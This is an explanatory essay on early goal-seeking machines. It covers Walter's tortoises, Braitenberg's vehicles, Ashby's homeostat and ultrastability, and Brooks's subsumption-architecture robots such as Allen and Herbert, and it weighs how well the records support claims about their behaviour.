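The tortoise's approach to the light looked clumsy. When the photocell detected the light, the steering stopped with the wheel at whatever angle it had reached, which was rarely straight ahead. The tortoise therefore drifted off course until it lost the light. The column then made nearly a full rotation before the photocell detected the light again. By then the tortoise was better placed, so the next run was more accurate. The tortoise thus reduced its heading error over repeated runs without ever measuring it, whereas the Moth measured how unevenly the light fell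 and corrected in proportion.

The tortoise also used positive feedback. Its shell hung on a rubber mount, and a bump or a steep slope closed a contact that fed the output of the second amplifier back into the first. The two amplifiers then stopped amplifying the photocell's signal and started to oscillate, which made the tortoise butt and turn. Light had no effect until the tortoise was clear. Walter pointed out in his notes that this interruption made the tortoise more likely to reach a lamp. Without it, the tortoise could have pushed against a table leg until its battery ran out. Neither the light response nor the touch response includes a route around furniture, so the detour clearly came from the interaction of the two reflexes.

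Walter was surprised that the tortoise, faced with two equal lights, went to one of them instead of aiming for the middle. If that light became too bright, it moved off towards the other. He later realised that the rotating photocell always detects one light before the other, so the tortoise responds to them one at a time. He joked that this met the medieval philosophers' standard for free will.

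Another surprise came from a small lamp that Walter had added so that he could see when the steering motor was off. One evening, a tortoise wandered into his hall and began to dance and squeal in front of a mirror. The light of its lamp, reflected in the mirror, had switched the lamp off. With the light gone, the lamp came on again, and so the cycle continued. (Two tortoises could also set each other off through their lamps.)

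### How well do the records support the stories?

The best-known story about the tortoise is that it returned to its hutch to recharge. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside the hutch. When the battery was full, the lamp's brightness triggered an avoidance response, and the tortoise turned away at the door. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened until the lamp no longer triggered this response, and the tortoise could drive in. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp would drive it out again. The falling battery voltage changed how the circuit responded to the light, so the tortoise needed no part to measure hunger or store the hutch's location.

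Carnegie Mellon University states as fact that the tortoises danced near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in. Holland considers the scheme sound in principle but found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. Walter admitted that most tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way to the hutch. The lamp eventually set the first hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charging system to its replacement.

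Walter's long-exposure photographs are good evidence for a smaller claim. The tortoises carried lit candles, which left bright trails on the film, and two of the photographs show a tortoise called Elsie entering the hutch from different sides. The trails have different shapes, as one would expect from a photocell that turns in only one direction. A BBC newsreel of the tortoises is less useful because part of it runs at double speed, the obstacle response on one tortoise wasn't working, and someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the final run into the hutch.

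Holland checked other photographs against the captions that Walter wrote or at least approved. According to one caption, Elsie circled a lamp at a distance because it was too bright. But she could have traced the same circle by repeatedly losing the light and finding it again, so the picture doesn't prove that the avoidance response caused it. The photograph of the choice between two candles is puzzling because Elsie makes a long run towards the second candle with no light in the right position to guide the last half of it. In the mirror photograph, the reflection of the candle on Elsie's back far outshines that of her small lamp. The mirror dance may well have happened, but her regular movement to and fro in this picture looks more like approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass than like the irregular dance Walter had drawn.

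In 1996, a team at the University of the West of England built two working replicas. They copied a surviving tortoise from a batch made in 1951, because the original pair had apparently not lasted beyond that year. The replicas can therefore help to show what the later design does, but they can't establish what Elsie did in Walter's living room. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) describes a later model that is further from the original, a LEGO tortoise with a small computer whose program has separate levels for moving, steering, sensing light and avoiding obstacles. At most, such a model can show that these responses are enough to produce the behaviour, not that Walter's two tubes produced it.

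### Braitenberg's four wirings

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg simplified the design further in his 1984 thought experiments. His Vehicles 2 and 3 have a sensor and a motor on each side, with a wire from each sensor to one motor. The wires can run to the motor on the same side or cross to the other. They can excite the motors, so that more light makes them run faster, or inhibit them, so that more light slows them down. These two choices give four possible wirings.

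Suppose a lamp is ahead of a vehicle and to its left, so that its left sensor reads 0.8 and its right sensor reads 0.5. Let an exciting wire set a motor's speed equal to the reading, and an inhibiting wire set it to one minus the reading. The vehicle turns towards its slower wheel.

| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Average speed | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
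| 2a | Same side, exciting | 0.8 | 0.5 | Right, away from the lamp | 0.65 | Fear |
| 2b | Crossed, exciting | 0.5 | 0.8 | Left, towards the lamp | 0.65 | Aggression |
| 3a | Same side, inhibiting | 0.2 | 0.5 | Left, towards the lamp | 0.35 | Love |
| 3b | Crossed, inhibiting | 0.5 | 0.2 | Right, away from the lamp | 0.35 | Explorer |

*Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking* (Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó, 2019) gives the turning rate as the speed of the right wheel minus that of the left, divided by the distance between the wheels. With a top speed of 10 centimetres a second and wheels 10 centimetres apart, all four vehicles turn at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) a second. Unlike the Moth, which had a bridge to compare its photocells, these vehicles have no part that compares their sensors. The comparison happens because two wheels on the same body turn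 at different speeds.

Vehicles 2b and 3a both turn towards the lamp. As 2b comes round to face it, both readings rise and both motors speed up, so the vehicle hits the lamp at high speed. In 3a the motors slow down as the readings rise, and the vehicle comes to rest in front of the lamp. It stops there only if its wiring is matched to the lamp. Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues point out that the motors have to reach zero speed exactly at the brightest point. With the rule used here, a lamp that never raises the readings above 0.9 leaves both wheels turning at 0.1, and the vehicle creeps past it.

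The other two vehicles turn away from the light. Vehicle 2a speeds up near the lamp and slows down as it gets away, though according to notes from the University of Sussex, it may still hit a lamp directly ahead. Vehicle 3b slows down near the lamp and can come to rest facing away from it, but the slightest disturbance makes it drift off (Ferworn, 2017). *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) reproduced the patterns of 2a, 3a and 3b in simulation, including 3b's slower movement near the light.

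The analysis by Pequeño-Zurro and colleagues implies that even 3a tends to swing from side to side as it corrects itself when it starts slightly off a straight approach. They added a second signal that adjusts each wheel according to the change in the opposite sensor's reading. This signal makes the vehicle move faster when it faces the source and slower when the source is behind it, and it improved the vehicle's paths in their simulations.

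The motors in Braitenberg's Vehicle 4 speed up as the light gets brighter, but past a certain point they slow down again. According to the Sussex notes, one version might approach a source, turn away when the light becomes too strong, and circle back repeatedly. Walter's tortoise did something similar with two relays that switched at different brightnesses.

Braitenberg described these machines on paper, and others soon built similar ones. *Braitenberg Creatures* (Hogg, Martin and Resnick, 1991) describes 12 robots made from LEGO bricks with simple electronic circuits inside.

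### Why building is easier than guessing

Braitenberg called the general lesson he drew from his vehicles the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the introduction to a simulator, explains that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Braitenberg added that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it.

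Dawson and colleagues attached a pen to a LEGO version of Vehicle 2, a robot with two light sensors controlling two motors. It drew a long, tangled line as somebody moved a light around in front of it. Someone who had only the drawing might try to reproduce it with a long program that listed every stretch and turn. Such a program could match the line, but it would put all of the complexity inside the robot, leaving out the moving light.

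The table of vehicles shows another reason why guessing is hard. Vehicles 2b and 3a turn towards the lamp at exactly the same rate, although every wire in one differs from the matching wire in the other. An observer who records only which way they turn can't tell them apart. An observer could distinguish them by their speeds, but only if they knew that speed matters.

The law compares two kinds of work and doesn't guarantee that a builder will get the intended result. One of Dawson's students tried to make one vehicle follow another by mounting a light on the leader. The second vehicle never followed, even when she used stronger lights. Other people noticed that the two were interacting in complicated ways she hadn't planned. Even a fully known design can take a lot of work to understand. Braitenberg introduced his vehicles in 32 pages, and UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About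 Intelligent Behavior* reports that a later book took 250 pages to work out their possible paths mathematically.

Cosmologists and biologists usually face the uphill problem, because they have to infer a mechanism from its behavior. Shalizi, in a review of Braitenberg's book, takes some encouragement from Braitenberg's law, because it suggests that nature's mechanisms may be less complicated than they look. That is a reason to try simple explanations first, but it isn't evidence that a particular animal has a simple mechanism, since a complicated one could produce the same path.

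An observer can learn more by interfering than by watching. Suppose that the Moth, a tortoise, Vehicle 2b and Vehicle 3a are all heading for the same lamp, and someone switches it off, leaving the room dark. Vehicle 2b stops, because its motors run only on light. Vehicle 3a speeds up to its maximum, because light no longer slows its motors. The Moth drives straight on at its usual speed, and the tortoise goes back to its looping search. Switching off the lamp lets the observer distinguish four machines that had seemed to be doing the same thing. Walter saw the need for this kind of test in his list of seven states. He thought an observer could recognise four of them just by watching, but would have to operate on the system to find out which element was driving the other.

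## Can a machine find a goal that nobody gave it?

Henry Singleton had to connect the Moth's photocells to its tiller the right way round. If he had reversed the connection, the cart would have steered away from light until somebody repaired it. Ashby wanted to know how a machine could correct such a mistake by itself. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, dab at it with a paw or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits close enough to keep warm without getting burned, and moves back if the fire gets hotter. Ashby assumed that the brain is a mechanism, and asked what changes inside it when an animal learns and why the change is usually for the better.

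Nothing in the nerve cells determines what counts as better. Ashby imagined an engine driver who sees a red signal and bends an elbow to close the throttle. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens it. So the same nerve activity can be right or wrong, depending on where the driver stands. Trying to build a brain by picking parts that each do the correct thing would therefore be no use. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes Ashby's approach as treating the organism primarily as a purposeless machine, so its purposeful behaviour has to be explained rather than assumed.

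### Limits, and what happens at them

Ashby began by defining "better" in measurable terms. An *essential variable* is a quantity closely tied to an animal's survival and linked to the other essential variables, so that a large change in one soon upsets the rest. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 inch is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will quickly kill him. Each essential variable has a range that the animal can tolerate. The glucose in human blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The cat by the fire is behaving adaptively because it is keeping its skin temperature within limits.

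An ordinary stable system, such as a thermostat, has fixed connections, while an *ultrastable* system can change its own. When one of its variables reaches a limit, a setting inside the system jumps to a new value, and the settings keep jumping until the variables stay within bounds. The jumps don't have to be in the right direction, because the system drops the bad settings and keeps the first one that works.

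Ashby compared two automatic pilots, each connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. When the plane starts to roll, an ordinary automatic pilot keeps making the roll worse. An ultrastable one also makes it worse at first, but once the roll passes a limit, it tries other connections until one brings the plane level. Ashby wrote that one could safely join such a pilot to the ailerons at random, though this would be safe only if the search ended before the plane reached the ground.

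### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet that served as a needle. A wire on the needle dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the needle's position. The unit turned this voltage into a current proportional to the needle's distance from the centre. The current went to a coil in the unit itself and to coils in the other three units, where it pushed their needles. Moving one needle therefore disturbed the other three, and their movements in turn disturbed the first.

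A reversing switch on each connection set the direction of the push, and an adjustable resistor set its strength. With some combinations of settings, the needles moved to the centre and resisted being displaced. With others, they moved away from the centre faster and faster.

The operator could choose the settings by hand or leave them to four stepping switches, one in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ or 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. If a unit's needle moved outside its permitted range, about 45 degrees on either side of the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the needle came back. At one combination every two and a half seconds, trying them all would take about eleven days.

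Ashby had wired the values onto the homeostat's switches in a fixed order, so the machine did not draw random numbers as it ran. The values were random only in having no relation to the problems the machine would meet. The positions of the needles and switches at any moment determined everything that followed, but someone who could see only the needles would think that the machine had spontaneously changed its behaviour. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), stresses that Ashby rejected any innate power of self-reorganisation. The phrase "the machine changes its own wiring" is convenient shorthand, and should be taken to mean only that one level of the machine reset another.

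### From disturbance to new stability

In one recorded run, Ashby joined three units in a ring, so that needle 1 pushed needle 2, needle 2 pushed needle 3, and needle 3 pushed needle 1. He fixed the link from 3 to 1 so that needle 1 always moved opposite to needle 3. He controlled the link from 2 to 3 by hand, and a stepping switch controlled the link from 1 to 2.

Ashby first pushed needle 1 down. Needles 2 and 3 followed in turn, and needle 3 then forced needle 1 back up, so the ring was stable. He then reversed the link from needle 2 to needle 3. Now when needle 1 moved down, needle 3 moved up and pushed needle 1 further down. The needles moved further and further from their starting positions until the relay closed and the stepping switch began to move. The switch stopped at a setting that made needle 2 move in the opposite direction to needle 1. When Ashby pushed needle 1 down again,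 the needle came back.

| Stage | Needle 2 moves with needle 1? | Needle 3 moves with needle 2? | Needle 1 moves with needle 3? | A push on needle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | Yes | No | Dies away |
| After Ashby's reversal | Yes | No | No | Grows |
| After the search | No | No | No | Dies away |

The machine had compensated for one reversal by making another elsewhere in the ring. No part of it could detect which link Ashby had changed. A reversal anywhere in the ring would have driven the needles out of range and started the same search.

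Perhaps Ashby's best demonstration used a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine, so he couldn't have prepared the machine for it. He joined the needles of two units with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The homeostat became unstable, searched for new settings, and settled. When he gently lifted the fibre away, it became unstable again, because the new settings kept the needles steady only with the fibre in place.

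In another run, Ashby acted as an animal trainer. He pushed needle 1, and if needle 2 moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing needle 3 out of its range. Needle 2 moved the same way in the first two tests and the opposite way in the next three. Ashby saw punishment as just a way to make the unwanted response unstable.

Ashby thought that animals learn by the same principle. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When the biologist Herbert Jennings disturbed it with a cloud of carmine grains, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water it was drawing in, then shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. This resembles the homeostat's behavior, but Jennings reported that the animal usually tried its responses in the same order, starting with the mildest. That looks more like an inherited routine than a search through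 unrelated settings. Ashby admitted that direct evidence for suitable switching mechanisms in living things was "almost entirely lacking".

### How long does the search take?

Suppose that each new setting has a probability $p$ of being stable, whatever came before it. The machine always makes at least one trial, and with probability $1-p$ it is then back where it started. The average number of trials $E$ therefore satisfies

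$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

A single unit connected only to itself can use any setting that pushes the needle back towards the centre. About half of the settings do this, so the search should take two trials on average. Ashby twice reversed the connection of such a unit, and the unit needed one trial the first time and four the second.

The search becomes too slow when the machine has to satisfy many conditions at once. Ashby supposed that a setting has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and that finding a setting for one environment takes a second. Finding a setting that suits three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries. Adding units to the machine causes a similar problem. Two variables with random links between them form a stable pair only one time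 in four, and Ashby's tests of larger random systems suggested that the chance soon becomes very small. He concluded that a homeostat as large as a brain would take forever to find a stable setting.

He then compared three ways in which a thousand parts might become stable, assuming each part had a one-in-two chance of success in any second. Either all the parts had to succeed in the same second, or they succeeded one after another, or each succeeded independently. His printed times for the last two cases don't match his formulas, apparently because he multiplied by one half when he should have divided by it.

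| How the parts settle | Average time | Ashby's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $1/p^N$ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | The same |
| One after another | $N/p$ | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Independently | About $1/p$ for each part | Half a second | 2 seconds for a typical part, about 11 for all of them |

The corrections don't change his point. If the parts can settle separately, each one that succeeds stays settled while the others go on searching. But if all 1,000 must succeed in the same trial, a single failure means they all have to start again. Ashby pointed out that crystals also grow from a solution piecemeal. Billions of molecules would never fall into place at the same moment, but a molecule can join a crystal that has already begun to form.

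The parts of an animal also have to work together, so they can't be completely separate. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver who can only just keep the car straight, and who mounts the pavement when trying to change gear. The learner has to make steering independent of gear-changing while still coordinating the movements within each. Ashby proposed systems in which many variables stay constant much of the time. A constant variable passes on no disturbance, so these variables divide the system into temporary compartments. The homeostat did not work like this. It could not be partly adapted. A child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two, as Ashby noted, but the homeostat usually lost its old solution when it found a new one. If it adapted to one environment, then to another, and then returned to the first, its second search there was no quicker.

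### Does whatever lasts have a purpose?

Wiener based his 1954 argument on this machine: purposeless arrangements don't last, so whatever remains looks purposeful. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* gives Ashby's later, more abstract version. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so a system that comes to rest has moved from a large set of states to a small one, and in that sense has made a selection.

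The same is true of a stone that rolls down a hillside and stops at the bottom. It has passed through many states and stayed in one, where it may remain for a million years. Ashby knew that his idea of stability applied to stones too, and he quoted the physiologist Ivan Pavlov as saying that a stone, like an animal, exists only while its internal forces balance the external ones. But in his preface he wrote that a tendency towards stability would mean little in an inert system. He also quoted the psychologist William McDougall, who compared a billiard ball, which stays wherever someone puts it, with a guinea pig, which runs back to its hole when taken from it and tries to get round or over anything that blocks the way.

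Disturbance strengthens the persistence argument. Suppose a homeostat is equally likely to reach two settings, one that survives half of all random knocks and another that survives 99 in 100. The first will last for two knocks on average and the second for a hundred, so in the long run the machine will spend about 98 per cent of its time in the second. Ashby proved the general result that a setting surviving a proportion $k$ of knocks gains a weight of $1/(1-k)$. A machine that is repeatedly knocked will therefore usually be in a setting that withstands knocks well, even though nobody selected it for that.

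Even this doesn't distinguish the homeostat from the stone, since by the same reasoning granite outlasts chalk. It also doesn't favour machines that correct themselves over machines that cannot move. If one position of the stepping switches had happened to lock the needles in the centre, the homeostat would have kept that setting through every knock without correcting anything. Persistence counts as goal-directed behaviour only if the system lasts *because* it acts, using its own energy to reduce the effect of a disturbance, as the needles did when they pushed back. Unlike a thermostat, the homeostat also replaced its way of correcting errors when the old way stopped working. This made it more like the guinea pig, which looks for another route when the usual one is blocked.

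The homeostat's purposeless states also weren't transitory by nature. If Ashby had disconnected the stepping switches, a needle in a runaway would have swung as far as it could go and might have stayed there indefinitely. That state was transitory in the real machine only because Ashby had fitted a relay that closed at 45 degrees and changed the settings.

Death eliminates failures in nature as the relay does in the homeostat, a parallel Ashby drew himself. Natural selection rests on the truism that the dead cannot breed, and he thought that learning rests on a similar one, that unstable behaviour tends to destroy itself. But in Wiener's account of Darwin, living things vary and also tend to follow the pattern of their ancestors, while the homeostat only varies. By Ashby's own definition of trial and error, each trial merely differs from the one before and does not build on it. A species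 can keep a slightly better eye and improve it over many generations, but the homeostat discards a setting that almost worked just as it discards a hopeless one. Natural selection can therefore produce results that a search like the homeostat's would never reach in the time available.

### Who chose the limits?

The obvious objection is that Ashby gave the homeostat its goal. He decided that the needles should stay within 45 degrees of the centre, and he built a relay to enforce it. The machine only found a wiring that met his requirement. On this view, he had moved the goal from the connections to the relay without showing that a machine could create one.

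Ashby's own discussion of how to change a machine's aim supports the objection. If someone changes the limits of a variable from 0 and 5 to 15 and 20, the machine will search for settings that hold the variable in the new range. Changing what the machine senses has the same effect. Ashby considered an ultrastable system whose input has to stay between 0 and 10. If the input is $5a - 20$, where $a$ is some outside quantity, the system will look for a way to hold $a$ between 4 and 6. If the input becomes $5a + 5$, it will look for a way to hold $a$ between −1 and 1. Similarly, a mobile machine that seeks bright light will go to red places if someone puts a red filter over its sensor, and to green places if the filter is green. In each case, a person can decide the machine's goal without knowing how the machine will reach it.

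The best reply is that an animal's limits are also set from outside, so if this means that the homeostat has no goal, a cat has none either. A cat inherits the skin temperature at which it gets burned and the blood pressure at which it dies, along with nerves that respond before it reaches those limits. Ashby listed six things that an animal's genes would have to specify to make it ultrastable, including which variables are essential and where the switching points lie in relation to the fatal limits. He suggested that natural selection could supply them in small steps. A mutation might add one mechanism that switches an animal to a different response when it is in distress, and if this helped the animal even slightly, later mutations could add more.

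This reply refutes the view that a creature must choose its own ultimate ends to have goals, but it doesn't show that the homeostat created a goal. The homeostat's designer chose its limits, so the cat, whose limits nobody chose, is a better example of a goal that nobody gave. Wiener remarked that a machine designed to avoid certain breakdowns will look for purposes it can fulfil. This fits the homeostat only if "purposes" means ways of meeting a standard that the designer has already set. The homeostat did find such ways, including one, in the case of the glass fibre, that its designer had not foreseen.

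Passing a limit also has different consequences for the homeostat and for a cat. The homeostat came to no harm when a needle passed 45 degrees, and Ashby could have set the relay at 30 degrees instead. A cat that gets too hot dies, whatever the temperature at which its nerves respond. Living things can also fail to respond to something that harms them. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who had been born unable to feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a fracture and dislocation that she had never complained about. Her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Heat could still damage her body, but without pain the damage didn't change what she did. In the homeostat, by contrast, a signal changed its behaviour although nothing was damaged. Some philosophers hold that a system has goals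 of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does.

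## How did Brooks's robots get things done without a planner or a stated goal?

Ashby's homeostat had to get everything right in the same trial, and it usually lost its old solutions. In the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, avoided both problems by giving up random search. He got one simple response working on a robot, left its wiring unchanged, and added the next response on top. This produced a *behaviour-based robot*, in which many simple sensor-to-motor processes run at once, without a central model of the world or a planner.

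In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) credited the tortoises built by the cybernetician Walter with goal-seeking behaviour. He thought such robots had gone no further because vacuum tubes were too bulky for a small robot to carry many of them, and because nobody had a good way of describing behaviour in smaller pieces. By the 1980s, microprocessors had largely solved the first problem, and Brooks worked on the second.

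### Sense, model, plan, act

Most earlier mobile robots repeated a sequence of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. The best known was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. Someone typed a goal on a teletype. A computer outside the robot analysed pictures from Shakey's camera and added what it found to a description of the rooms, written in formal logic. A planning program called STRIPS used that description to produce a list of actions for Shakey. Shakey therefore had an *explicit goal representation*, an internal state that stands for the goal and that the machine uses to choose its actions.

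In *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991, Brooks described how much help Shakey needed. Its rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges, whose faces were painted different colours to make the edges easy to find. The walls were evenly lit, and dark baseboards marked where they met the floor. Even so, robots of this kind often took one to five minutes, or longer, to go through the sequence once. Another, the Stanford Cart, failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows made it misjudge its position.

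Brooks thought the slowness and the fragility both came from the model. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990), he explained that every sensor reading contains some error, and that a robot's own movement adds more error between readings. New readings therefore never quite match the stored description, and the robot has to work out which to trust. A robot that responds directly to its present readings has no stored description to correct. Brooks also pointed out that Shakey's basic actions, such as pushing a block, were tight feedback loops that didn't use the model. These loops handled details the planner couldn't predict, such as exactly how a large block would slide.

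Brooks also had a practical objection to building a robot as a chain of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, he noted that such a robot can't run until every link exists, and that improving one link later may mean changing its neighbours too.

Shakey could still pursue a new goal that someone typed in, which most of Brooks's early robots could not do. Brooks wrote in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched all of Shakey's abilities in a more ordinary setting, such as an office.

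### State machines and wires

Brooks called his alternative the *subsumption architecture*. It divides a robot's control system into observable behaviours, such as avoiding objects or wandering, rather than into stages of processing, as older designs did. Each behaviour is a layer made of a small network of *augmented finite state machines*.

A finite state machine is always in one of a few states and follows fixed rules for moving between them. Brooks found that sixteen states were more than enough for any machine he had written by 1986. The machines are "augmented" because each also has registers, which hold the latest number to arrive on each input wire, and timers, which can trigger a change of state after a set delay.

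Each machine on Brooks's first robot does little. One of them, called Avoid, waits until it has received both a desired heading and a force, which represents how strongly nearby obstacles should push the robot away. It then adds the two and sends a command towards the motors, unless the resulting movement would be trivial, lasting less than about a second. Either way, it then goes back to waiting.

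The wires between machines are fixed and run one way. They carry small numbers, typically 8 bits long, and the same number may represent a leg position on one wire and a distance on another. The receiver doesn't acknowledge messages, and each new message overwrites the old one. Brooks wrote that it was not unusual for a machine to send ten messages for every one the receiver examined. Losing most messages does little harm when each is an updated version of the last.

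A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways.

- **Suppression** acts on a machine's input. A wire from the higher layer blocks the usual messages and puts its own in their place.
- **Inhibition** acts on a machine's output. A wire from the higher layer blocks the messages and puts nothing in their place.

In the first version, a single message took over the wire for a preset period. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each message blocks the wire for only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it breaks down and stops sending, the lower layer gets the wire back within two ticks, and no part of the robot has to detect the failure.

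The builder starts with the lowest layer, tests it on the robot until it works, and never changes it again. The next layer may read signals from the first and suppress or inhibit some of them, but the first layer keeps running and would still work without the layers above it.

In 1986 Brooks listed eight levels that a robot might reach in this way. The first six were avoiding contact, wandering, exploring, mapping and planning routes, noticing changes, and reasoning about objects. The seventh was making and carrying out plans to change the world, and the eighth was predicting how objects would behave. So he hadn't ruled out planning at that stage, but he had left most of it until late, and he had finished only the first two levels and part of the third.

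### Allen meets a person

Allen was the first robot to use the architecture. It was about 43 centimetres across and 76 high, with a ring of twelve sonars that measured distance by timing echoes. Most of its control system ran on a separate computer, linked by radio. Brooks had tested the design only in a detailed simulation when he wrote the 1985 memo, but he reported on the physical robot in the journal version.

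Suppose Allen is standing still with its three layers running. After the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a machine in the top layer, which explores, inhibits wandering and starts a scan for open space. The scan usually picks the most distant point in the room. A machine called Pathplan receives this as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, and sends a heading to Avoid, a machine in the middle layer. Without Pathplan's heading, Avoid would receive a new random one about every ten seconds, and the robot would wander.

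The Avoid module combines the heading with a force from the bottom layer. That layer treats each sonar echo as a push away from whatever returned it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. While the way is clear, the heading outweighs this force and Allen sets off towards the far point.

The person now comes closer to Allen's path. In this illustration, the person is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the heading pulls with strength 1, and an object one metre away pushes with strength 0.5. Together, the two forces turn Allen 4 degrees to the right when the person is two metres away, 24 degrees at one metre, and 63 degrees at three quarters of a metre. If the person steps directly in front while Allen is rolling forward, a separate reflex in the bottom layer stops the motors.

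The detour has taken Allen off its line. After each movement, the robot reports how far its wheels have actually turned it and carried it, and the top layer adds up these reports. Pathplan compares the total with its target and sends a new heading from Allen's current position. When the total is close enough to the target, Pathplan stops sending headings, and the random ones get through again. The robot goes round the person and reaches its destination even though Pathplan has no rule about people and the bottom layer has no information about the destination.

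An object straight ahead can cancel the heading in the same sum without turning the robot to either side. Something similar happened when a sonar error led Allen to pick a target beyond a wall. The robot usually came to rest where the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly balanced, and Avoid then sent no command. After a few seconds, the robot started a new scan, which gave it somewhere else to go.

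Brooks reported that the physical robot, Allen, had wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though he added that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. With only the bottom layer running, Allen found an empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, it still reached its target when people walked in front of it, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles. The exploring layer was supposed to find open corridors with cameras, but that part wasn't ready, so Brooks used the sonars instead. He described these demonstrations without reporting the number of trials.

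By the definition above, Pathplan contains an explicit goal representation, because its angle and distance stand for the end to be reached and it uses them to choose headings. The claim that such robots have no stated goal therefore fits only the two lower layers. Brooks described the top layer in 1991 as selecting a goal to head towards, but also said that it needed no explicit representations. Both statements can be true only if "explicit" means something narrower, such as a symbol that a central reasoning program can read and manipulate.

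Some of the smaller robots relied on interacting reflexes instead of a stored target. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose whole control system fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer moved a car towards anything that moved, and a lower one stopped it when something was too close in front. Together they made the car follow at a distance, although neither layer specified this. Squirt, which weighed about 50 grams, had one layer that drove it in a spiral until it reached a dark spot, where it stopped. Another layer waited for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, then sent Squirt straight towards where the noise had been. When that movement timed out, the search for darkness began again. Over time Squirt moved from one hiding place to another, closer to wherever people were making noise, and this drift depended as much on the room as on the robot.

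### Herbert and the soda can

Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's students, took the approach further with Herbert, a robot that wandered through offices looking for empty soda cans, picked one up, and returned with it to where the robot had started. His 1989 report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes over 40 behaviours spread across 24 small processors. The behaviours didn't send one another messages. Each read the sensors and generated commands, and a network with fixed priorities determined which command reached the motors. No behaviour could hold information for longer than three seconds.

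A robot with those restrictions can't follow a plan, since it has nowhere to store one or record which step it has reached. Herbert completed the task because each action changed something that the sensors for the next action could detect.

| What the sensors detect | What Herbert does | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, doorways and obstacles | Wanders from room to room | A can comes into view |
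| A can-like shape in the laser scanner's view | Drives until the arm is in line with it | The wheels stop |
| The wheels are not turning | Starts moving the arm to search | The arm's own sensors reach the can |
| The can is near the hand | Places the fingers on either side of it | The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers |
| The beam is broken | Closes the hand | The fingers are now around the can |
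| The hand has grasped something | Pulls the arm back | The robot is free to move on |
| The fingers are a can's width apart | Navigates by its homeward rules | Herbert arrives where it started |

Herbert's arm started because the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the laser system that a can was ready. This gave the robot flexibility that Connell didn't have to program separately. If somebody put a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, even though the robot had skipped the search. By the same reasoning, anything else that broke the beam would have set off the grasp.

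Herbert found its way home without a map. It used a magnetic compass to tell which way it was facing and followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". One set of rules applied while its hand was empty and another once it held a can. If Herbert had been travelling west along a corridor and had turned right into an office, it would leave the office heading south, and a left turn would send it back east, the way it had come. The rule would fail if Herbert had first reached the door from the other direction, so the outward rules had to prevent that. Herbert's designers had worked out the geometry of the trip in advance and divided it between the two sets of rules.

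The trip home could take much longer than three seconds, so Herbert still needed some kind of memory, and it used the position of its fingers. As long as they were around a can, the homeward rules applied. If the can slipped out and the fingers closed, Herbert should have gone back to its outward rules and started looking for another can, without any part recording that something had gone wrong.

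Brooks reported that Herbert had found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times, and navigated for many hours. It had done the whole job, from searching to returning with a can, only once, in a final demonstration. He blamed the hardware, because the chips worked loose from their sockets after an average of 15 minutes at most. The evidence for the separate skills is fairly good, although he did not say how many attempts had failed. The one complete run shows that the skills can combine as Connell intended, but it is very little evidence of how often they would.

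### How Genghis walks

Genghis was a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long, weighing roughly a kilogram. Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forwards and backwards and one to raise and lower it. The robot could crudely measure the force on each of its twelve motors, and it had two whiskers, two tilt sensors, and six infrared sensors that detected moving warm bodies. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, described building the robot's control system in eight stages, without changing any earlier stage.

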